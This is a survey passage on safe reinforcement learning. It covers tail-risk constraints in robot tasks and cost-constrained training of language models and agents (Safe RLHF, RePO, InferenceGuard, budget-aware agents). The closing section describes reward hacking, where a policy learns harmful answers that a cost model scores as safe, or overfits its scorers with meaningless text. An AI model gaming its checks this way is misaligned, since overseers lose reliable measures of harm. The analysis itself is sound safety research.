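OQ-SAC was tail-safe on every seed for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant. On Walker2d it was tail-safe on four of five seeds, and the fifth reached 28.3. It was not tail-safe on any navigation task.

The locomotion results do not show that an agent needs a tail-aware method. The worst tenth of episodes can have an average cost at most ten times the overall mean, so any policy with a mean cost of 2.5 or less is tail-safe with a budget of 25. OQ-SAC's mean cost was below 2.5 on all four tasks. In Tetteh and Fleming's further tests, replacing the CVaR penalty with a penalty on mean cost left the policies tail-safe on HalfCheetah and Hopper, and so did removing the optimistic exploration. On Hopper, both simpler versions also returned more than the full method, at 1,246 and 1,162. An ordinary multiplier with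 a training budget of 5 or 10 instead of 25 also produced tail-safe policies on both tasks, though with only one seed. WCSAC is tail-aware but was tail-safe on only two of the four tasks, HalfCheetah and Ant.

### Why navigation is harder

Tetteh and Fleming argue that an agent can control the tail only if it can often produce safe episodes with high returns. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, at least 99.5% of OQ-SAC's episodes were within the budget, and their median return was above 2,900. Safe episodes on PointGoal2 had almost no return. On PointButton1, some safe episodes had a high return, but only 7% of all episodes were safe.

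Part of this explanation is arithmetic, since a CVaR limit on the worst tenth requires at least 90% of episodes to be within the budget. That doesn't explain why navigation agents cannot reach that share without giving up the task. Tetteh and Fleming suggest the reason may be that the hazards lie where the robot has to go. A running robot, by contrast, can presumably stay just below its speed limit and keep most of its reward.

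They tested the effect of hazards by changing the number of them in PointGoal1, with one seed and the same penalty weight throughout.

| Hazards | Return | Episodes within budget | Average cost of the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.9 | 90% | 40.9 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 94% | 116.2 |
| 4 | 27.3 | 62% | 82.3 |
| 8 | 26.8 | 34% | 176.9 |
| 16 | 6.8 | 63% | 397.2 |

With one hazard, 90% of episodes were safe and had a high return, yet the policy was not tail-safe. With two hazards, only six episodes in 100 went over budget, but their average cost must have been at least 177 for the worst tenth of episodes to average 116.2. A stronger penalty might have made the policy tail-safe in the one-hazard case, where the tail cost was closest to the budget.

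Tetteh and Fleming acknowledge that they cannot separate the type of task from the outcome, because the tail was controlled in every locomotion task and in no navigation task. Most results also rest on three seeds, and each tail estimate rests on ten episodes.

### Conflicting results on navigation

McCarthy and colleagues got better results on modified versions of PointGoal1 and PointButton1. They cut episodes to 400 steps and used a budget of 10, the same per step as Tetteh and Fleming's. They also trained with ten seeds, for five million steps instead of one million.

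| Method on modified PointGoal1 | Return | Mean cost | Average cost of the worst half | Average cost of the worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with multiplier | 35.1 | 15.5 | 25.4 | 31.0 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.25 | 32.1 | 3.9 | 7.2 | 10.6 |
| ORAC, α = 0.25 | 32.8 | 3.9 | 7.2 | 10.0 |

ORAC reduced the average cost of the worst quarter of episodes to the budget while keeping 93% of the return of the method with an ordinary multiplier. McCarthy and colleagues did not report the worst tenth, but its average cost can be at most 2.5 times that of the worst quarter, and so at most 2.5 times the budget. The lowest figure in Tetteh and Fleming's comparison of standard algorithms was 4.4 times the budget. The two studies' results differ on whether a navigation agent can greatly reduce its tail cost and still do the task. The difference may be due to the longer training or to the modified simulation,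 which also used longer time steps.

The advantage was smaller on PointButton1, where some of the obstacles move. ORAC met the limit on the worst half of episodes, at 9.6, but when trained to meet it on the worst quarter, it exceeded the limit, at 12.7. In a third test, a controller had to keep a building comfortable through random power cuts. ORAC kept the worst 5% of months within the limit, but its reward was −1,299, compared with −606 for the expected-cost method, which broke the limit even on average.

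Other recent work leaves the question open. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) combines a quantile critic with a multiplier that follows CVaR, and had the lowest cost on seven of ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks. But Tetteh and Fleming point out that its main results are mean costs, which do not show whether the worst episodes improved. *BCPPO* (2026), a tail-aware version of PPO, uses a measure of disagreement during training but offers no strict guarantee on tail risk.

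## Language models and software agents, from 2023

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If we treat the model as a policy, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and an episode is one complete answer. The cost signal is difficult to obtain because no sensor can detect a harmful answer the way a simulator can detect a robot touching an obstacle. Developers therefore usually have to learn the cost from human judgements.

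Software agents are language models that run code and call other programs. Their developers may want to limit how many tokens, steps or tool calls an agent uses, as well as how much harm it does. A program can count tokens and calls exactly, so these resource budgets don't rely on a learned cost, which can be inaccurate.

### Safe RLHF

Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r. The scores rest on the assumption that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Under this assumption, people prefer an answer with a 2-point lead in 88% of cases. The language model then learns to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

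A single score has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated the two. Crowdworkers first labelled each answer safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness. Crowdworkers agreed with each other on 69.0% of helpfulness rankings and 66.5% of safety rankings, compared with 61.7% when a single ranking covered both.

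A cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings in the same way, giving higher scores to more harmful answers. The rankings determine only the differences between scores, because adding 10 to every cost would not change any predicted preference. A budget needs a fixed zero point, so Dai and colleagues also trained the cost model to give positive costs to answers labelled unsafe and negative costs to the rest.

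Their original goal was a cost of at most 0 for every answer. They considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and limited the average cost instead:

E[C] ≤ −m

where m is a margin that the designer can raise to make the limit stricter. Training uses the familiar Lagrangian loop with PPO.

Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. The share of answers to their test prompts that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In human comparisons, the model gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. By the standard Elo formula, people would prefer the final model to Alpaca about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% of the time for harmlessness. The constraint was not the only cause of these gains, because the second and third rounds also added prompts from researchers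 who had tried to provoke harmful answers.

A comparison with fixed penalties isolates the effect of the multiplier better. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100, and used the language model GPT-4 to judge the results. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results but still did worse than the adjusted multiplier.

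These results are now mainly of historical interest, since Alpaca-7B is small beside current models and the tests covered only single questions and answers. Later papers still use the formulation. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same loop to models that also take images, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text.

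### Safe answers that offset harmful ones

Costs in robotics are normally zero or more, so a limit on expected cost also limits the violation probability through Markov's inequality. Safe RLHF gives safe answers negative costs, so the inequality no longer applies. Suppose 90% of a model's answers have a cost of 1 and the other 10% have a cost of −9. The average cost is 0, so the model satisfies a limit of 0 even though 90% of its answers are harmful.

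The two-route robot would have the same problem. With a budget of 0.5, it may take the fast route on half of its trips. If the slow route had a cost of −5 instead of 0, the mean cost would be p − 5(1 − p), where p is the fraction of trips on the fast route. The robot could then take the fast route on 92% of trips and would slide on 18% of trips instead of 10%, although the fast route is as dangerous as before.

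Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this effect "safety compensation". They demonstrated it with a model whose average cost was below the limit even though nearly half of its answers were harmful. Further training under that limit did not make the model safer, because the limit was no longer binding.

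Their algorithm, rectified policy optimization (RePO), returns to the goal of a cost of at most 0 for every answer. It replaces C with max(0, C), so a very safe answer counts as 0 and cannot offset anything. Each update has three steps:

1. Generate a batch of answers and score each one for reward and cost.
2. For answers with a cost of 0 or less, improve the reward alone. For the others, improve (reward − λ × cost) / (1 + λ).
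3. Raise λ in proportion to the batch average of max(0, C), up to a fixed maximum.

Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, λ never falls. No policy can have an average of max(0, C) below 0, so Slater's condition fails and a finite multiplier may not exist. With ordinary sampling, a language model also gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so training can approach the limit but not reach it.

The table compares the two methods on two starting models. The cost model and GPT-4 judged answers to partly different sets of prompts.

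| Starting model | Training | Change in helpfulness score | Average cost | Safe according to cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | – | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
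| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

When Safe RLHF was applied to Llama, 23% of the model's answers had a positive cost, but the negative costs of other answers outweighed them and kept the average far below 0. RePO cut that share to under 9% without making the model less helpful.

### High confidence in the average

Safe RLHF has another weakness, which is that a model can meet the limit on its training prompts and miss it on new ones. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test before anyone uses the model. They set aside some of the prompts and train on the rest with a stricter limit, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost. They then measure the cost of the model's answers to the m unused prompts and calculate

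average cost + t × (standard deviation) / √m

where t comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on the tolerated error δ. If the result is within the limit, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer may go back to an earlier model.

Suppose the limit is 0, δ is 0.1, and the answers have an average cost of −0.2 with a standard deviation of 5. With 4,000 prompts, the upper confidence bound on the average cost is about −0.1, so the model passes. The bound rises to about 0.12 with 400 prompts, and the model fails because the sample is too small to rule out an average above 0.

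The guarantee resembles a chance constraint, but δ is the probability that the whole procedure returns a model whose average cost is too high. The guarantee does not limit how often the returned model gives a harmful answer. In the example, if the costs are normally distributed, about 48% of the answers from the model that passed have a positive cost.

Chittepu and colleagues assume that the sample average follows a normal distribution, which is reasonable for large samples, and that users will send the same kinds of prompts as in the test, though they acknowledge that people may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection. They also take the cost model as given in their guarantee. They trained this model on rankings alone, without the safety labels that Safe RLHF uses to set the zero point, so a cost of 0 does not correspond to any human judgement of what is harmful.

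In 30 trials with a small model and δ = 0.1, the procedure never returned a model that broke the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 successes in 30 trials would happen only 4% of the time, so the result supports the guarantee, though narrowly. In another test, with one trial per limit, the new method met the two strictest limits, −9 and −12, while Safe RLHF missed both. When GPT-4 compared the two methods on 100 prompts, it rated the new method's answer more harmless in 46 cases and less harmless in 29.

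### A budget for each answer

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, aim to keep every answer within a budget. They add the remaining budget to the state and leave the model's weights unchanged. They also extend Sauté RL's guarantee for infinite penalties to language models.

The theorem requires costs that are never negative. A developer would therefore have to cut off raw Safe RLHF scores at zero before using them, or a run of harmless text could pay for a harmful sentence. It also concerns the optimal policy, which nobody can compute for a real language model. The practical algorithm, InferenceGuard, searches for a good answer instead:

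1. Sample several possible continuations of the text, each a fixed number of tokens long.
2. Use a small network, the critic, to predict whether each continuation will lead to a finished answer within the budget, and how helpful that answer will be.
3. Give a large penalty to continuations that the critic expects to exceed the budget, keep the best of the rest, and repeat until the answer is complete.

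If every continuation looks unsafe, the algorithm blocks the tokens that it has just tried in those positions and samples again.

With a budget of 10, InferenceGuard kept 91.04% of Alpaca-7B's answers within the limit, and 100% of those from Beaver-7B-v3, which had already gone through Safe RLHF. The theorem's probability of 1 does not carry over to Alpaca because the search considers only a few continuations and relies on a critic that can be wrong. Ji and colleagues also adapted other search methods by subtracting a multiple of the cost. Some of these had a reasonable average cost, but none kept every answer within the budget, and they were needlessly cautious with answers that were already safe. One competing method stayed safe mostly by giving very short answers.

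"Safe" here means within the budget according to a learned cost model. Ji and colleagues defer work on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

### Budgets for tokens, steps and tool calls

An agent that takes many turns to complete a task has to divide its resources among those turns. Outside software can stop the agent at the limit, but an agent that plans badly will then have used up its budget without finishing. In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) trained agents to plan for whatever budget the user gives them. After every turn, the agent reads a message with its total and remaining budget.

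The experiments used two Qwen3.5 models, with four and nine billion parameters. On AppWorld, the agent writes Python code to complete everyday tasks in simulated apps, with a budget for steps, tokens or calls to the apps. On BabyAI, it moves through a grid with a budget for turns. Each agent learned to manage one type of resource across many budget sizes.

Two of the reward designs come from a chance constraint, which requires that for each training budget b, the probability that total use exceeds b be at most 0.05. A single limit for all budgets together would be weaker, because an agent could meet it by exceeding the budget on 10% of tasks with tight budgets and on none of an equal number of tasks with generous ones. Each budget therefore has its own penalty, which rises when more than 5% of attempts exceed that budget and falls when fewer do. Lamb and colleagues cap the penalty so that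 solving a task over budget never scores worse than failing within it. Because of the cap, an agent may continue to exceed a budget more than 5% of the time.

The table compares eight of the rewards. Each gives 1 for a solved task, before any deduction. The third column shows what an agent earns if it solves a task after using 1.5 times its budget. The last column shows the average gap to the best method at each budget, in percentage points of tasks solved within budget.

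| Reward | Rule | Return at 1.5 times the budget | Gap to best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual | Learned price for overspending, plus half the relative excess | 0.25 to 0.75 | 2.92 |
| Gate | No reward over budget | 0 | 3.33 |
| Linear-Cost | Deduct half the fraction of the budget used | 0.25 | 3.75 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | Deduction rises smoothly with the excess | 0.54 | 3.82 |
| Gate-Neg | −1 whenever over budget | −1 | 6.00 |
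| Rate | Learned price only | 0 to 1 | 7.46 |
| Trunc | Stop the attempt at the budget | 0 | 7.56 |
| Linear-Mag | Deduct half the relative excess only | 0.75 | 14.01 |

Dual did much better than either of its two parts alone. The parts complement each other because the training algorithm compares each attempt with the average of eight attempts at the same task and budget. If all eight fail and overspend, the learned penalty lowers every score equally, so the agent learns nothing from it. The deduction for the size of the excess still separates small overruns from large ones. Gate is simpler than Dual and did almost as well. It also beat Trunc, which suggests that an agent learns something useful from attempts that continue past the limit.

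Lamb and colleagues compared all the trained agents with the original model and a model trained only on task success. The original nine-billion-parameter model stayed within its token budget in fewer than half of its attempts and solved 37% of tasks within a budget of 36 steps. Training on success alone helped, but that agent still often exceeded the budget. The better budget rewards improved both compliance and success within budget, including at budget sizes absent from training and on a separate benchmark for personal assistants. Gate-Neg generally led to the highest compliance but somewhat fewer tasks solved. No reward produced perfect compliance at every budget, so Lamb and colleagues advise developers to keep an outside cutoff if the limit is strict. Most of their comparisons use one training run per method.

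Developers of much larger models also penalise resource use in training. According to Lamb and colleagues, Kimi K3 used a fixed penalty like Gate-Neg, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used a linear one like Linear-Cost. Both penalties have preset weights and do not specify how often a constraint may be violated.

A resource budget is a poor substitute for a safety limit. In AppWorld, sending someone money uses one call, the same as looking up documentation. A tight budget could even make an agent less careful. With a budget of 10 steps, the agents trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate and Dual made about 1.9 calls per step, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32. Combining calls saves steps, but the agent does not see the result of one call before it makes the next.

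### Web agents with several costs

*Web Agent Agentic Reinforcement Learning Decision Model Under Multi-Cost and Failure Risk* (Ma, Yue and colleagues, 2026) combines resource budgets with a limit on failures. The agents search websites, compare prices and fill in forms. Each agent has separate budgets for the number of requests, the delay and the cost of failed operations, with a Lagrange multiplier for each. A further penalty depends on the conditional value at risk (CVaR) of failures, because a failed form submission or a block by the website is rare but serious.

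The experiments covered roughly 800 to 1,500 tasks, with limits of 35 requests, an average delay of 600 milliseconds and a failure cost of 7.

| Agent | Requests per task | Delay (ms) | Tasks completed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 10–12 | 500–600 | 72.3% | 18.2% |
| Budgets only | 8–10 | 600–700 | 74.8% | 16.1% |
| Budgets and failure risk | 7–9 | 500–650 | 77.1% | 14.4% |
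| With CVaR | 6–8 | 550–650 | 80.5% | 12.5% |

The agent with CVaR completed the most tasks and failed least often, but the table is weak evidence that the budgets caused this. The budget of 35 requests was not binding on average, since even the unconstrained agent used far fewer. The unconstrained agent also met the delay limit, while the agent with budgets only was at or above it. The weight on failures rose from 1.0–1.5 without constraints to 2.0–3.5 with CVaR, so the agents did not face the same conditions. The averages also don't show how many individual tasks stayed within each budget.

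### What the cost signal measures

For tokens and requests, the cost signal is exactly the quantity the designer wants to limit, but for harm it is only an estimate. A cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds correctly classified 85.8% of answers as safe or unsafe. If it makes mistakes equally often on both kinds of answer, and 2.45% of answers are truly harmful, it would label about 16% of answers harmful, and most of these would be false alarms. The language model would then fail a chance constraint that allows at most 5% of answers to be labelled harmful, although its true rate is well within that limit.

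Training can also make the estimate worse, because the policy learns to produce whatever lowers the measured cost. Peng and colleagues used the same cost model to train their models and to calculate the shares of safe answers in their table. The GPT-4 figures are a more independent check, and their shares of safe answers for the trained models are 23 to 39 percentage points lower. Part of that gap comes from the different prompts, since the GPT-4 figures for the untrained models are also about 20 points lower.

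Peng and colleagues also had to scale the reward and cost terms in each update carefully, because the language model may otherwise overfit to the two scoring networks and write meaningless text that gets good scores.

A Lagrange multiplier cannot correct errors in the cost model. If the policy learns to write harmful answers that the cost model scores as safe, the measured cost falls below the budget and the multiplier falls too. To notice the problem, a developer needs a second measure of harm that is not used in training, such as the crowdworkers' safety labels for the final answers in Safe RLHF.
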